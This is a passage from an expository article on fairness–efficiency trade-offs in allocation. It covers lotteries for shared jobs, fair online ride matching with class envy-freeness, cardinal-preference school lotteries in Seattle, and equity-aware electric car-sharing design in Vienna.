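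The last row of the table is the most extreme case of levelling down. Suppose group 1 could fill two jobs alone and group 2 could fill three, but one job is shared, so there are only four in total. Fairness requires each group to get the same fraction of the jobs it could fill alone. In whole numbers, that means either two and three, which would take five jobs, or zero and zero. Without a lottery, the only fair outcome is therefore to hire nobody. If a lottery gives the shared job to group 1 with 60% probability, the groups expect 1.6 and 2.4 jobs, which is 80% for each, and all four jobs are filled.

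### When requests arrive one at a time

Those results assume that the planner knows all the people and jobs in advance. Borst and Springer (2026), in *Beyond the Half-Approximation*, consider a platform, such as a ride-hailing service, that knows its drivers in advance but has to assign each ride request as it arrives, even if the requests come in the worst possible order. Without a fairness rule, the best method can guarantee 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%, of the matches that would be possible if the platform knew every request in advance.

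Their fairness standard is class envy-freeness. At level α, each class of drivers gets at least α times what it could have got from the requests assigned to any other class. All earlier methods that guaranteed a fixed level of class envy-freeness could guarantee only half of the possible matches.

Borst and Springer's method for requests that can be divided has two phases, separated by a threshold γ between 0 and 1:

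1. While some driver who can serve the request is less than a fraction γ full, split the request equally among the classes that have such drivers.
2. After that, give the request to the least full driver who can serve it, whatever their class.

They prove that this guarantees

fairness = 1 − *e*^(−γ) and efficiency = 1 − *e*^(γ−1) ÷ (γ + 1).

They also prove that no method can guarantee fairness α and an efficiency above

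(1 + α − *e*^(α−1)) ÷ (1 + α),

provided that it never leaves a request unassigned when a driver with room could take it.

| γ | Fairness guaranteed | Efficiency guaranteed | Upper limit on efficiency at this fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.25 | 0.221 | 0.622 | 0.624 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| 0.7915 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.589 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.576 |

The first increases in fairness reduce efficiency only slightly, and later ones reduce it more. At γ = 0.7915, where both guarantees are 0.547, the method loses 13.5% of the efficiency guarantee. Even the best possible method would lose 6.8%. If requests can't be divided, a related method has the same efficiency guarantee, but its fairness guarantee is only γ/2. These are all worst-case figures, so a platform with ordinary demand could lose much less.

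### School lotteries in Seattle

A fair allocation can fall short of the best possible one and still beat a baseline that ignores useful information. For instance, many school lotteries ask students to rank schools but don't ask how strongly they prefer one to another.

Suppose three students rank three schools in the same order, and each school has one seat. Sam and Tara value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.8 and 0, while Uma values hers at 1, 0.2 and 0. A lottery based only on the rankings gives everyone an equal chance at each school. Sam and Tara then expect 0.6 each and Uma expects 0.4, for a total of 1.6. A lottery that also uses the students' values can give Uma a 60% chance of her first choice and a 40% chance of her third. Sam and Tara each get a 20% chance of their first choice, 50% of their second and 30% of their third. All three now expect 0.6, the total is 1.8,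 and nobody would prefer another student's chances. This is a joint improvement and, in expectation, also a Pareto improvement.

*Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and He, 2026) estimates how large these gains could be for 898 students choosing among 11 Seattle schools. The baseline is probabilistic serial, a lottery that uses only students' rankings of schools. All students accumulate chances of admission at the same rate, each at their highest-ranked school that still has room.

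When the number of seats was the only constraint, using the strength of students' preferences raised average welfare by 0.053, equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of the average student's chances from their worst school to their best. Requiring exact envy-freeness, where no student prefers another's lottery, kept 79% of that gain, about 0.042. A stricter system, in which students use equal budgets of artificial money to buy chances at common prices, raised welfare by only 0.002. That figure comes from the best market outcomes the researchers could find, so better ones may exist.

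Envy-freeness therefore lowered a student's chances by about one percentage point compared with the unconstrained optimum. The real loss may be smaller. Eraslan and colleagues find that, in large markets, students have more reliable reasons to report their preferences truthfully under exact envy-freeness than under looser rules. If families exaggerated their preferences under the unconstrained system, a district would not get the full 0.053.

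However, the gain over the baseline does not necessarily mean that fairness and efficiency both improved. Probabilistic serial is already envy-free, and envy-freeness does not measure differences between groups, so the gap between two groups of students could widen while average welfare rises.

### A cheap trade-off in Vienna

In *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems*, Zhou, Sherkat-Masoumi and Bodur (2026) planned a car-sharing network for part of Vienna using four weeks of real trip requests. Their method chooses the stations, chargers, number of cars and trips to serve. Long trips drain the battery and keep the car out of use while it recharges, so an operator has a financial reason to favour short ones. The equity gap is the difference between the percentage of low-energy trip requests served and the percentage of high-energy trip requests served.

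They traced how revenue changed as the permitted gap shrank. The ranges in the table cover the four weeks.

| Plan | Gap in service rates | Revenue | Trips served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | 19–29 points | 13,301–15,137 | 376–384 |
| Last plan before revenue falls sharply | 9–14 points | 13,243–15,068 | 378–385 |
| Near-equal service | 0–0.1 points | 10,113–10,513 | 273–313 |

Closing about half of the gap lowered revenue by 30 to 137, or at most about 1%. Closing the rest lowered it by a further 2,734 to 4,059. The near-equal plans often had fewer stations and chargers than the revenue-maximising ones and served at least 63 fewer trips a week. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these plans reach equality mainly by giving up profitable trips, another form of levelling down, rather than by adding capacity.

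Raising the worse-served group's service rate without requiring equality avoided the sudden fall. In three of the four weeks, that rate rose from 62–66% to 73–77%, while revenue fell by 476 to 731. In separate simulations, fairness cost less when the operator had a larger budget for cars and chargers.

The middle plan in the table narrows the gap by giving up a small amount of revenue, at most 137. This is a trade-off rather than a joint improvement in revenue and equity, because the baseline already has the highest revenue that the researchers could find. An operator choosing the plan has to decide that the smaller gap is worth the lost revenue.

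Counting trade-offs with small efficiency losses as joint improvements would inflate the share of joint improvements. In the refugee study with known arrivals, expected employment fell by less than 2% at two of the four fairness strengths, so a researcher who ignored such small losses would report a share of 50% when the true share is zero.

If the Vienna operator were a city that cared about trips served instead of revenue, the middle plan would improve both efficiency and fairness in at least one of the four weeks. That week had only 376 trips under the revenue-maximising plan but at least 378 under the middle plan, which also narrowed the gap.
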